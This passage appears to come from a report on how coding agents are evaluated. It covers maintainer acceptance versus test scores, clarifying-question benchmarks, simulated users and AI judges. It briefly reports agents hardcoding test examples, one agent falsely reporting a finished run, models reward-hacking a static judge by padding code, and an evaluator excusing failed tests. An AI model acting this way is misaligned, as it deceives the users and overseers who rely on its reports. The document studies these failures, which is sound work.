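Averaged over the five models, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. Together, the two gaps imply the following averages:

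| | Attempts that pass the tests | Attempts accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 58% | 23% | 34.9 |
| Adjusted | 58% | 33% | 24.2 |

METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches. The average share was about 60% before the adjustment and a little over 40% after it.

The adjustment depends heavily on the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty from that small sample. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 29 points. If maintainers recognised some of the human patches and accepted them for that reason, the 68% is too high and the gap is overstated. But the adjustment ignores that maintainers can also accept bad patches by mistake. If they accepted one in ten of the passing patches that deserved rejection, the adjusted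 acceptance rate would be 29% instead of 33%.

METR also counted every attempt that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. It checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where valid work had failed the tests. The patches were not a random sample, and the faulty tests OpenAI found in the same benchmark suggest the problem is more common. The estimate in the previous section, which is for stronger agents, is that 7 to 12 of every 100 attempts are correct but fail the tests. If maintainers accepted those at the same rate as the human patches, the adjusted gap would shrink by 7 to 12 points, and at least half of it would remain.

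A more basic objection is that the study compares agents' first drafts with finished human patches. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR accepts this and says its result does not show a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The gap measures how wrong someone would be to treat passing patches as finished work.

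The value of feedback depends on what it contains. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Working alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code unnecessarily in 64% of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 edited it in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When a program that checks for violations of the project's rules reported none, the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs. Simply telling an agent to look again may thus make good code worse. A maintainer's comments would be more useful, but the maintainer would have to write them.

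### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting a patch that had passed the tests:

- It did not fix the problem or had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code in the project.
- Its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

Patches rejected for the first two reasons are false passes that stronger tests can catch, but a program with the third kind of defect may behave perfectly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example from a C++ project. The task was to create a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints warnings to the standard error stream (the channel programs use for error messages), and to use it for every warning in the project. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through LOG_WARNING and the rest directly to the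 error stream.

Today the user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes LOG_WARNING to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there, and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer who set the task treated this as a reason to refuse the merge. No test of the current program's output could detect the fault, because it appears only after someone makes another change.

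As models improved, the reasons for rejection shifted. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found core faults in more of its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 then passed the tests more often, but its acceptance rate barely rose, because many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed and were unacceptable only because of their quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality of the code. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

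METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. Giving an agent the project's style guide may well prevent some of the rejections. It would probably help less with patches that did not fix the bug, which The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. The agents' runs came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, whose harness at the time tended to produce lower scores than the models' developers reported.

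### The gap is clear, but its growth is not

The difference in level is well supported. The adjusted gap is 24.2 points with a standard error of 2.7, so chance in the selection of patches cannot explain it. It appears in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. It is still 20.6 points when METR counts only models that were the best available when they came out. The results are also very similar when a patch counts as accepted if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so maintainers' pickiness over final details does not account for the gap.

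The size of the gap in other projects is less certain. The standard error accounts for variation among patches but not for the choice of the four maintainers. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the large gap for pytest may be due as much to a strict reviewer as to a difficult project.

METR also found that acceptance improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result is weak. Its standard error is 5.5, so it falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. With only the leading models, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn the difference is reversed.

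The gap could be widening without agents getting worse at the things maintainers care about. METR's figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year. If maintainers had accepted a constant 58% of passing patches, the adjusted gap would have grown by about 12 points a year, slightly more than it did. The data are therefore compatible with passing patches being as acceptable at the end of the period as at the start.

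METR also expressed the gap in terms of time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
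| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR calls this roughly a sevenfold overstatement for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The individual values are rough because most tasks in SWE-bench Verified take similar amounts of time and the calculation has to extrapolate beyond them. The right-hand column doesn't rise steadily, which is another reason not to infer a trend from five models.

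According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expects such gaps to matter less soon, because even a tenfold gap closes fast when capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, a sevenfold gap takes 8 to 17 months to close, so agents released in the second half of 2026 might reach 50 minutes by the maintainers' standard. This assumes that the maintainers' horizon grows as quickly as the one based on tests, which the study could not establish. If both grow at the same rate, the tests will keep overstating agents' abilities by the same factor.

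### Evidence from newer models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the blind review with models released this year. The closest work is FrontierCode, the benchmark that contains the LOG_WARNING task. It comes from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers built its 150 tasks from their own projects and specified what they would require before merging a solution. A patch that breaks any essential requirement scores zero, and other patches earn points for quality.

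In June 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The agents had received each project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style, so written instructions alone had not solved the problem. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the 100-task set, according to Cognition's data recorded by the model directory LLM Reference. That score is not strictly comparable with the earlier 34.3%, because it comes from a revised version of the benchmark that gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

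FrontierCode cannot show whether the gap that METR measured has narrowed, because its tasks are deliberately hard and its scores combine whether the code works with how good it is. Maintainers wrote the requirements, but tests and language models check whether the code meets them. The company that runs the evaluation also makes a coding agent.

Merge rates in ordinary projects can look better. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined 387 agent-written pull requests that changed build code, the scripts that turn a project's source files into a finished program. Developers merged 61.4% of them, mostly as soon as the automated checks had passed and without further edits. The developers made real decisions with their usual tools, but the study covers only one kind of code, in projects whose standards may be lower than scikit-learn's. Merge rates also depend on factors other than the patch. *Why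 Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) studied 8,106 attempted fixes and linked the unmerged ones to timing and workflow as well as to failing tests and incomplete work.

A merge also doesn't prove that a fix works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to make software faster. In most of the merged fixes that included tests, those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they gave the maintainer no evidence of an improvement.

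Maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more of the code. If agents also do the later maintenance, duplicated functions and thin documentation might matter less. METR considered this possibility in 2025 and thought it somewhat unlikely, because such standards become more useful as a project grows. Any repeat of the study will have to allow for changing standards, since a higher acceptance rate could mean either that agents write better code or that maintainers ask for less. Including the same 47 human patches would help distinguish these explanations. If maintainers accepted well over 68% of them, their standards would probably have loosened.

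## What if the request does not say what the user wants?

Suppose the clinic already has its booking system, and the manager asks an agent to "email patients a reminder before their appointment". That leaves three kinds of gap for the agent to fill:

- Details in the repository. The system already has a function for sending email and a setting for patients who have refused it. The manager mentions neither, but an agent can find both by reading the code.
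- Details only the user knows. Reminders have to go out 48 hours ahead, because the clinic charges patients who cancel later than that. Nothing in the code says so.
- Preferences the user discovers on seeing a result. The manager tries the new feature, notices that a patient with three appointments on one day gets three emails, and decides she would rather send one. She had no opinion about this beforehand.

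A hidden test can fairly check that the agent skips patients who have refused email, since any agent could have found the setting. A test for 48 hours is unfair if the agent has nobody to ask, because an agent that picks 48 passes and one that picks 24 fails, though neither knew more. Nobody could have written a test for the combined email in advance, because there was no right answer yet. The manager could add a test afterwards, but it would be based on her reaction to one agent's version. Another agent might have sent each patient a weekly summary, and she might have liked that just as much.

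### Does the agent look before it edits?

An agent can always try to find out from the repository whether the reported problem still exists. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified, applied the human fix for each, and gave agents the issue as if it were still open. The agents should have left the program alone, though they could edit tests, comments and documentation. The five models tested made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

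The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the program alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue text only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to solve the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the problem, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the problem, then fix it or do nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

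The last instruction, which allowed the agents to do nothing, also made them leave broken code unchanged more often. The researchers applied a faulty fix to 150 issues and ran the two models again. With only the issue text, Sonnet 4.6 left the broken code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the instruction, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. Both models left broken code unchanged more often than correct code. The two sets of issues differ, so the size of that difference means little, but there is little sign that the agents could tell the cases apart. An evaluation needs both kinds of case, because an agent that never edits anything would get a perfect score on the 200 fixed issues.

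### Experiments with clarifying questions

To find out whether agents ask for information they cannot look up, researchers usually remove some details from a complete task and give the full version to a second language model that plays the user. The original tests still apply, so researchers can compare an agent that has to ask for the missing details with one that was given the full task.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o also played the user, answering only from the full issue and otherwise saying it didn't have the information. When the prompt required agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score with full information, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

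When asking was optional, most models were bad at judging when to ask. Even with strong encouragement, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 18% of the shortened issues, though it asked needlessly on only 3% of the complete ones. Llama 3.1 asked questions on 93% of the complete issues, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any.

The questions also differed in quality. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and then asked about the behaviour the user wanted. Qwen 3 Coder and Deepseek-v2 asked straight away, and some of their questions were about things they could have looked up themselves. When the simulated user told Qwen 3 Coder which files to change, it often searched for them anyway.

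The vague issues people write contain more error messages and code than shortened issues do. The models may also have been trained on some of the answers, since these tasks are public. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw Qwen 3 Coder fill in missing details from its training.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made lucky guesses much less likely. They adapted 300 tasks, half from SWE-bench Pro and half from a benchmark of database queries, and put three to five gaps in each. For example, one query asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. They kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time when they had no one to ask. While working, the agent could question a simulated user, which supplied the missing detail if the question targeted a gap and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The table shows how many tasks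 each model passed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These pass rates make the agents look worse at asking than they were, because an agent passes a task only if it resolves every gap. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the query tasks. At that rate, it would pass a task with four independent gaps only 14% of the time.

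Many gaps in the request became clear only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions but not examine the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. A tool that asks all its questions before the agent starts would therefore miss most of the gaps.

Newer models do fairly well on individual requirements. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), agents question a simulated client and then build new software. GPT-6 Astra met 88.5% of the requirements and Claude Fable 5.1 met 86.7%, but both met all of a task's requirements less often. The tasks differ too much from those of Trinh and colleagues to show whether models have become better at asking questions.

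### Charging for needless questions

An agent could find every missing detail by asking about everything, and its user would soon stop answering. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine two measurements. Precision, P, is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap. Recall, R, is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. Their score is

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In their example, an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of a task's five gaps. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so it scores 14.5%.

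Every task in that benchmark is incomplete, so it cannot measure whether an agent asks needless questions about a clear request. *CONTRA* (2026) uses 419 incomplete tasks and 80 complete ones, and any question about a complete task lowers the agent's precision.

Ask-F1 also ignores how much harm a wrong guess does. Suppose each question costs the user two minutes, and each unresolved gap leads to a wrong guess that takes either 10 or 30 minutes to put right. For a task with five gaps, the total cost in minutes is:

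| What the agent does | Ask-F1 | Cost if a wrong guess takes 10 minutes | Cost if it takes 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks 4 questions, resolves 4 gaps | 89% | 18 | 38 |
| Asks 50 questions, resolves 4 gaps | 14.5% | 110 | 130 |
| Asks nothing | 0% | 50 | 150 |

If mistakes are easy to fix, an agent that asks nothing is better than one that asks 50 questions, but Ask-F1 ranks the silent agent last whether or not mistakes are easy to fix. An evaluator who can estimate the effort of answering questions and fixing mistakes should score agents on the total.

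Some wrong guesses do far more harm than wasting 30 minutes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gives agents vague instructions for operating software systems and records separately whether the agent acted on the wrong target, did more than it should have, asked a question or refused. An evaluator can then penalise deleting the wrong database much more heavily than asking a needless question.

If an agent stops to ask a question and nobody is there to answer, the evaluator still has to score the attempt. *AM-Bench* (2026) gives it the average result of three runs in which the same agent had full information. This is generous, because a vague question gets the same score as one that would have obtained the missing detail.

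### SWE-INTERACT

The simulated users described so far answer questions but never look at the work. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, built one that does. They took 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks and gave a language model the complete instructions for each, including the exact names that the tests depend on. The model does not see the tests. A session then goes as follows:

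1. The simulated user sends a short, incomplete request.
2. The agent proposes a plan, and the user comments on it.
3. The agent writes a version, and the user inspects it with commands for searching and reading files. It cannot edit the code or run the tests.
4. The user corrects something or adds a requirement, and the agent revises its work. They repeat this until the user has handed over all the instructions.
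5. The original benchmark's checks grade the final version.

In one session, the user asks for a layer that lets a single network connection carry several streams of data, and leaves the internal design to the agent's judgment. Over the next few messages, the user objects to the form of one function, then to the names of the settings, then to a missing function. The agent can learn from these objections what the fixed tests require, so the tests are much fairer than in the pylint task described earlier, where the agent could not learn the required name.

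The table compares these sessions with ordinary runs in which the agent received the full instructions at once.

| Model | Full instructions at once | Through the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

Withheld information seems to explain only part of the drop. Another version of the test used a more neutral user, which gave the requirements when the agent asked. With the same model playing both users, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of tasks with the neutral user and 22.7% with the demanding one. GPT-5.5 solved 29.3% and 25.3%. Both had solved about half when they got the instructions all at once, so most of their drop remained even with the neutral user. With only 75 tasks, the difference between the two users could be due to chance.

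Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify what went wrong in 287 failed sessions. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each accounted for about a third of the labels, and misunderstandings or bad assumptions for about 14%. Another 12% of the labels were for requirements the simulated user had never mentioned, so these were probably false fails.

The strongest models could also fill in much of what the user had left out. One request was about how the website Open Library imports author records. Given the same short description, GPT-5.5 wrote a plan that covered 96 of 100 points on a checklist of the full requirements, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's plan covered 19. GPT-5.5 may have found the missing details in the code, or it may have remembered them from training, since the task comes from a public benchmark.

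### Later instructions and unseen cases

The user in SWE-INTERACT has a complete set of wishes from the start and reveals them gradually. Unlike the clinic's manager, it never discovers a preference by looking at the result.

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses instructions written in advance to simulate a user who changes their mind. Its 26 tasks contain 227 rounds of instructions, 5 to 15 per task, and the agent builds on its own code from earlier rounds. Every task has at least one instruction that corrects earlier behaviour and at least one that conflicts with an earlier requirement. After each round, tests check all the requirements still in force, and the first failure ends the attempt.

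Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 54.0%. A round counts toward this score if at least one of four attempts reached and passed it. When the researchers instead started each round from a correct solution to the earlier ones, the same model passed 76.7% of rounds. They conclude that agents have trouble keeping their own code working as requirements change.

But some of the gap comes from ending each attempt at the first failure. An agent that passes each of nine rounds 77% of the time, whoever wrote the earlier code, would score about 34% if its four attempts always failed at the same points and about 70% if they failed independently. The observed 54% lies between the two, so the gap alone does not prove that agents have more trouble extending their own code.

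Giving every agent the same instructions can make the tests fair, but it means that nobody reacts to what a particular agent built. A real user would also have to notice what was wrong, perhaps after trying only a few examples. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *AgentSWE* how misleading a few examples can be. In 20 of their 25 tasks, a coding agent must build or extend another AI agent from a written requirement and two example cases. An AI judge then uses a rubric to score the result on six other cases, which the coding agent never sees.

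In 11 attempts at building from scratch, coding agents finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but the programs they delivered averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. The written requirement covers what the unseen cases test, so missing information cannot explain the drop. Some agents had fitted their programs to the examples, and one had written the two examples into its code. Another reported that its run was complete, although its program left four of the five required kinds of output empty in every unseen case. A customer who tried only the examples could easily have accepted such work.

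On two tasks, going from zero to two examples raised the average score by about 30 points, but going from two to four did not raise it further.

### What real users' reactions show

In practice, most clarification comes from users correcting the agent. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, users redirect agents until the result is acceptable, while agents ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

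*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, studies such reactions on a larger scale, using 125,528 trajectories, which are records of senior engineers at the company working with a coding assistant. After the opening request, 76.6% of rounds contained a neutral reaction to the assistant's work, 20.0% a negative one and 3.5% a positive one. Misunderstanding accounted for 21.1% of the reasons for negative reactions, or roughly 4% of all later rounds. Mistakes in carrying out the work accounted for 56.6% of the reasons.

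Qwen-Plus, a language model, labelled the reactions and was instructed to choose "neutral" when the signal was unclear. Its confidence was high for 81.8% of its negative labels but only 18.7% of its neutral ones. The neutral group therefore consists partly of reactions that the model could not interpret.

The Qwen Team suggests that users tend to go straight to their next request when the work is right and say something when it is wrong. Silence doesn't prove that the work is right, though, because users also stay silent when they haven't noticed a fault, have fixed it themselves or have given up. Suppose users complain about 20% of all work and never about good work. If they complain about 80% of faulty work, then 25% of all work is faulty, and so is about 6% of the work that drew no complaint. If they complain about only half of faulty work, those figures rise to 40% and 25%. We cannot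 tell from the record of reactions which case is closer to the truth.

Explicit reactions are more useful. The Qwen Team trained one model to prefer behaviour that drew positive reactions over behaviour that drew negative ones, and another to imitate the sessions. The first solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified and the second 54.2%. Since the benchmark's tests do not depend on Qwen-Plus, the difference suggests that Qwen-Plus's positive and negative labels contain information about the quality of the work.

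### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Studies outside coding give reason for caution about simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulators on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use software tools to help a user. The simulators made the tasks easier and gave uniformly positive feedback, whereas real users expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied the benchmark's retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated users made agents look too strong on moderately difficult tasks and too weak on hard ones.

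Coding benchmarks may share these problems. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. Raghavendra and colleagues tried to avoid this by modelling theirs on the most common type of user in *SWE-chat*, an experienced developer who writes short messages and objects to details. But their results still changed with the model that simulated the user. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 25.3% to 22.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 was the user, but lost by 24.0% to 30.7% when GPT-5.5 itself was the user. With only 75 tasks, differences of this size could be due to chance, so a small lead under one simulator is weak evidence that an agent is better.

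*SWE-Together* (2026) checked its simulator against the requests that users made in the original sessions. Across seven coding models, the simulator's recall was between 0.71 and 0.74 and its precision between 0.65 and 0.72, so it left out more than a quarter of the users' requests, and around a third of its output went beyond them. The narrow ranges suggest that it behaved about the same with all seven models, which matters for comparing them, but its sessions only roughly match the real ones.

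Matching old sessions can't show how a user would have reacted to a different agent. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tests simulated users on this, using moments when a real user objected to something the agent did. If a new agent avoids the mistake, the simulated user should not raise the same objection. For example, a simulated clinic manager should complain if an agent sends three emails in one day, but should not complain about duplicates if it sends only one.

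## Can rubrics and AI judges replace tests?

The clinic's manager also wants a booking page that is "easy for elderly patients to use". No test can check that directly, but she could write a rubric with criteria such as large text and one question per screen, and an AI judge could apply it to thousands of pages. How much an evaluator can rely on the judge's verdicts depends on what the judge sees and what the evaluator wants to use the verdicts to decide.

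### Building a rubric

A rubric for the page might include these criteria:

- The page offers only slots that are still free.
- After booking, the patient sees the date, the time and the doctor's name.
- A patient can cancel without telephoning the clinic.
- The text is readable on a phone.

Each criterion covers one thing, so two people looking at the same page should usually give the same answer. They might disagree if the criterion were "the page is clear and works well". In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed about 6% of the criteria they took from existing benchmarks. Some of these depended on personal preference or combined several conditions. Others required information that graders didn't have. For example, nobody can check whether a report uses the "most up-to-date" information unless the rubric specifies a date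 or a source.

*Trace2Eval* (2026) builds a rubric for coding agents from the reasons people give for preferring one result to another. The researchers refined the scoring instructions until human graders agreed closely, then settled the remaining differences to get a reference score. When they gave the same instructions to an AI judge, its scores didn't match the reference well enough. Over several rounds, they spelled out what evidence each score required, without changing the criteria or the human scores. The judge then matched human levels of agreement on several of the qualities it scored. Instructions that are clear to people may therefore need rewriting for a model.

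The evaluator also has to decide how to combine the criteria into a score. If the score is a simple average, a page that meets 25 of 26 criteria gets 96%, even if the one it fails is saving the booking. The evaluator can avoid this by giving zero to any page that fails an essential criterion, as FrontierCode does for patches.

### Reading the code, looking at the page and using it

A judge that reads the code can detect a duplicated function or a forbidden library, but it has to infer from the code what the program would do. A judge that looks at screenshots can detect overlapping text or the wrong colours, but only in the states somebody captured. A judge that operates the program can click a "Book" button and check the result.

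In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team built judges of these kinds for web pages. The static judge receives the source code and screenshots. It scores each criterion from 0 to 10, with 4 to 7 for partial work and the lower score in doubtful cases. It can't reliably check whether a form rejects bad input, or see a menu that opens only after a click.

The interactive judge works in three steps:

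1. A model reads the page's structure and the rubric, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicks, scrolling and text to type.
2. A program carries out the actions in a browser and records the results.
3. A judge model compares frames from the recording, together with the source code, with the rubric.

The Qwen Team chose a fixed list because an agent that decides each action separately costs more and can compound its mistakes. However, with a fixed list, the judge can't change its plan if the page does something unexpected.

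Models trained on the static judges' scores wrote increasingly long styling and JavaScript code because it raised their scores, a form of reward hacking. Code length stayed stable when models were trained with the interactive judge. The team also used this judge to choose the best of four attempts as training examples, which raised a model's score from 78 to 84 on a benchmark graded by people. The team doesn't report a control model trained on randomly chosen attempts, so some of the gain may come from the additional training rather than the judge's choices.

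### A good ranking can hide poor verdicts

The Qwen Team compared the static judge with people on 671 web tasks, using pages written by eight models. The rubrics averaged 25.9 criteria per task, and 38% of these concerned whether the page worked. The table gives two measures of agreement with human ratings. The rank correlation is 1 if the judge ranks the eight models in the same order as people do.

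| Judge and instructions | Rank correlation | Agreement on individual comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus, default | 0.810 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, strict | 0.810 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, default | 0.905 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max, strict | 0.905 | 36.1% |

Eight models form 28 pairs. The reported correlations imply that Qwen3.6-Max put 25 of these pairs in the same order as people did, and Qwen3.7-Plus 24. But Qwen3.6-Max agreed with people less often than Qwen3.7-Plus did about individual pages.

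The Qwen Team doesn't define "battle agreement" or explain how it counts ties, so it is unclear whether agreement of 34–41% is worse than tossing a coin. The team also counts 15,698 comparisons, although 671 tasks with 28 pairs each would give 18,788, and it doesn't explain the difference.

If there were no ties, 40% agreement would be worse than chance. If people called 40% of the comparisons ties and the judge called none, 40% agreement would mean that the judge and people picked the same winner in two-thirds of the rest. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because a judge that usually preferred the worse page could hardly rank the models so well. Either way, these figures don't justify relying on the judge's verdict about a single page.

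A judge can rank models well despite many wrong verdicts because the mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose people prefer model A's page to model B's on 60% of tasks, and the judge picks the page people prefer 70% of the time, whichever model wrote it. The judge then prefers A's page on

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of tasks.

Over 671 tasks, the judge has about a 98% chance of ranking A above B, but over 50 tasks the chance is only about 70%. For any one pair of pages, the judge is wrong 30% of the time, regardless of how many other pages it has graded.

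Averaging over more tasks doesn't remove a judge's bias towards one model. If the judge favours long code and B writes longer code than A, adding tasks can make the wrong ranking more certain.

*LH-Bench* (2026) found the same contrast on tasks that turn a visual design into working code. A domain expert made 135 side-by-side comparisons without knowing which agent had produced which result. The expert and the AI judges agreed on which agents were stronger and which were weaker, but only the judges distinguished between the top two.

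On individual runs, they hardly agreed at all. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two graders each accept 80% of work at random, they'll agree 68% of the time. If they agree 90% of the time instead, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.69. In *LH-Bench*, κ for the finished output was 0.08, barely above chance. There was only one expert, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement was due to that person's taste.

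### How much do experts agree?

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, provides the comparison missing from *LH-Bench*. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, so most of the work isn't software. Experts compared finished pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers also trained a model to make the same comparisons.

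The automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. This is close, but the five-point gap probably understates the difference in reliability. Suppose that each comparison has one right answer, that an expert gives it with probability c, and that everyone's mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

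c² + (1 − c)² = 0.71,

which makes c about 0.82. For the grader to agree with such an expert 66% of the time, it must be right about 75% of the time. A majority vote of three experts would be right about 92% of the time. Some comparisons have no single right answer, so these numbers are only a guide, but they show why agreement with one expert is a limited measure.

Asking the same judge three times may not bring the same benefit. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers about codebases five times and gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of 510 criteria. If a judge this consistent misreads a criterion, it will repeat the mistake each time.

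Patwardhan's team doesn't consider its grader a full substitute for experts and still recommends human comparison.

### Checking one criterion at a time

Judges do better when each question is narrow. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,458 yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of work met a single criterion. For the 843 questions about coding agents, the judge had to read the record of the whole attempt, which averaged about 49,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The rest were about research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens.

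Two groups of people independently labelled every answer and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers then settled the disagreements. The labelling took about 500 hours in all. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of two percentages: the share of met criteria that the judge recognised as met, and the share of unmet criteria that it recognised as unmet. Random guessing would score 50.

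| Judge | Coding agents | Research reports |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.4 | 91.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.5 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.0 | 91.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.8 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.6 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7 | 51.6 |

The best AI judges score nearly as well as people here. The human scores may be slightly too high, because the final labels came from the same people's answers, so any mistake both groups made counts as correct. But the researchers had removed the subjective and ambiguous criteria, which are the hardest to replace with tests.

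In one typical mistake, the judge had to check whether an assistant had avoided revealing hidden instructions that it was not supposed to mention. A user asked for a secret key, and the assistant refused, citing the hidden rule. The judge marked the criterion as met because the assistant had kept the key secret, even though citing the rule revealed part of the instructions.

On a 26-item rubric, a judge that is right 89.4% of the time will make nearly three mistakes on average, which may matter little if the item scores are averaged. But if a patch must meet ten essential criteria to pass and the judge's mistakes are independent, the judge will accept a perfect patch only about a third of the time (0.894¹⁰ = 0.33).

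### An evaluator for whole projects

Whole projects take longer to judge than a page, and a judge has to choose which parts to examine. The Qwen Team built an evaluator that turns the specification into a checklist, inspects the code and gives an overall score. The team assessed it on 104 tasks that each ask for a complete code library, with up to four versions per task written by different models. It measured how often the evaluator's top choice also scored best on the original project's tests.

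The team repeatedly rewrote the evaluator's instructions to deal with the problems it found. The loss in the table is how far the chosen version's test score fell below the best available one, averaged over all tasks.

| Version | Problem addressed or change made | Picked the best | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The evaluator read the code without running it | 57.9% | 0.086 |
| 2 | It tested separate functions but not the whole program | 63.9% | 0.088 |
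| 3 | It repaired the code before grading, reused existing tests or excused defects | 62.4% | 0.081 |
| 4 | It read too much of the codebase | 67.4% | 0.089 |
| 5 | The team added many detailed rules and prohibitions | 59.6% | 0.098 |

Repairing the code before grading hides the defects the evaluator is supposed to find, and so does excusing them. In some cases, a test failed and the evaluator argued that the program's different behaviour was acceptable.

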